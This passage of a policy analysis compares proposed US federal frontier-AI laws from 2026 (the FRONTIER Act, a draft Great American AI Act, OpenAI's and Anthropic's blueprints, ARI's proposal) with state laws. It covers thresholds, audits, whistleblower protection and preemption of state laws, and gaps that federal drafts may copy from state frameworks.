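Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would protect whistleblowers who are contractors as well as those who are employees, whereas SB 53 does not cover contractors. A worker who won a case could get their job back with double back pay. But the bill protects reports of breaches of federal AI law, so someone who warned of a danger that broke no rule might not be protected.

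In July the pair turned one part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under it, a developer of a model past 10^26 operations counts as *large* if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous 36 months, and as *very large* if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The $1 billion threshold averages only about $333 million a year, though it resembles the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample.

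Very large developers would need a licensed outside body to judge whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the weighing Anthropic adopted in version 3.0. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower section, so the June draft's protections seem to have been removed.

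OpenAI published its own blueprint two days before the June draft. It wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the three state laws and then override those laws. Under the blueprint, auditors would check a developer's internal controls and governance every year, and a federal agency would test models before release but could not block them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the auditors would test each company against its own framework.

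Anthropic's blueprint followed eight days after OpenAI's and would let the government block or reverse a release. By October the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess the developer as well as its models, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the company's spokesperson told AFP developers would also have to maintain a "robust security program". So both companies now ask Congress for some company-wide rules in areas where they already have programmes.

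ARI's proposal would regulate more of a company's internal workings than either. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its framework, which none of the three states requires. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developer's safety practices. Every quarter, the developer would report confidentially to the government on how much of its research AI was doing, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and how much of that work humans checked. It would have to report a major change within four business days. These duties would cover many of the concerns about internal use, but they would not apply to the imaginary company because its models are too small.

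Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, has no computation or revenue threshold. It would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of the law or certain serious dangers from AI. Congress has not passed it, but staff at the imaginary company could rely on it if it became law.

The White House accord also has no threshold. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September; NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which concern the company. But the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so it is better evidence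 that companies find company-wide duties acceptable than that such duties constrain them.

### Copying the gaps

A legislature that copies a framework may also copy its omissions. The FRONTIER Act's list of what a framework must cover is close to California's, which drew on the companies' practice. The bill's security item covers model weights, defined as the weights of frontier models, and its definition of catastrophic risk also depends on a frontier model. Even a developer that the bill covers would therefore have no express duty to protect a dangerous training method or to assess a small but dangerous model.

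The list also has no item on keeping agents contained during tests, although the bill counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident. Unlike California's list, it has no separate item on applying safeguards. Two other items refer to "such mitigation", so an item may have been lost in copying.

A law that copies existing duties can still change them and allow for later updates. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so the regulator could fill some gaps without waiting for Congress.

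The same official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right, the official would need the power to lower them instead, because better methods would let increasingly dangerous models fall below the thresholds. ARI's review is more flexible, since it would let the regulator adjust the computing threshold as that threshold becomes less reliable.

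ARI's main remedy is for the government to set standards that draw on the companies' practice but do not depend on it. Each revision would have to protect the public at least as well as the version it replaced. If the regulator had adopted Anthropic's firm thresholds, this requirement would have stopped the company from dropping them without an equivalent. The requirement might also make a mistaken early rule slow to remove, because the regulator would first have to show that a replacement was at least as safe.

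Gaps would do more harm if a federal law also stopped the states from filling them. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The June draft would override state laws on model development for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied in effect that companies need one national set of rules and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Khan is concerned that Congress could override working state laws before the federal government has the tests and auditors to replace them.

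Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors. It would override only weaker state laws, according to her 19 November summary, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

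Somebody would then have to decide which state laws are weaker. Illinois will require auditors to assess how a company has empowered its senior safety staff, while the July bill would require licensed outsiders to judge the governance of only the very largest companies. A court might struggle to decide which of the two protects people more.
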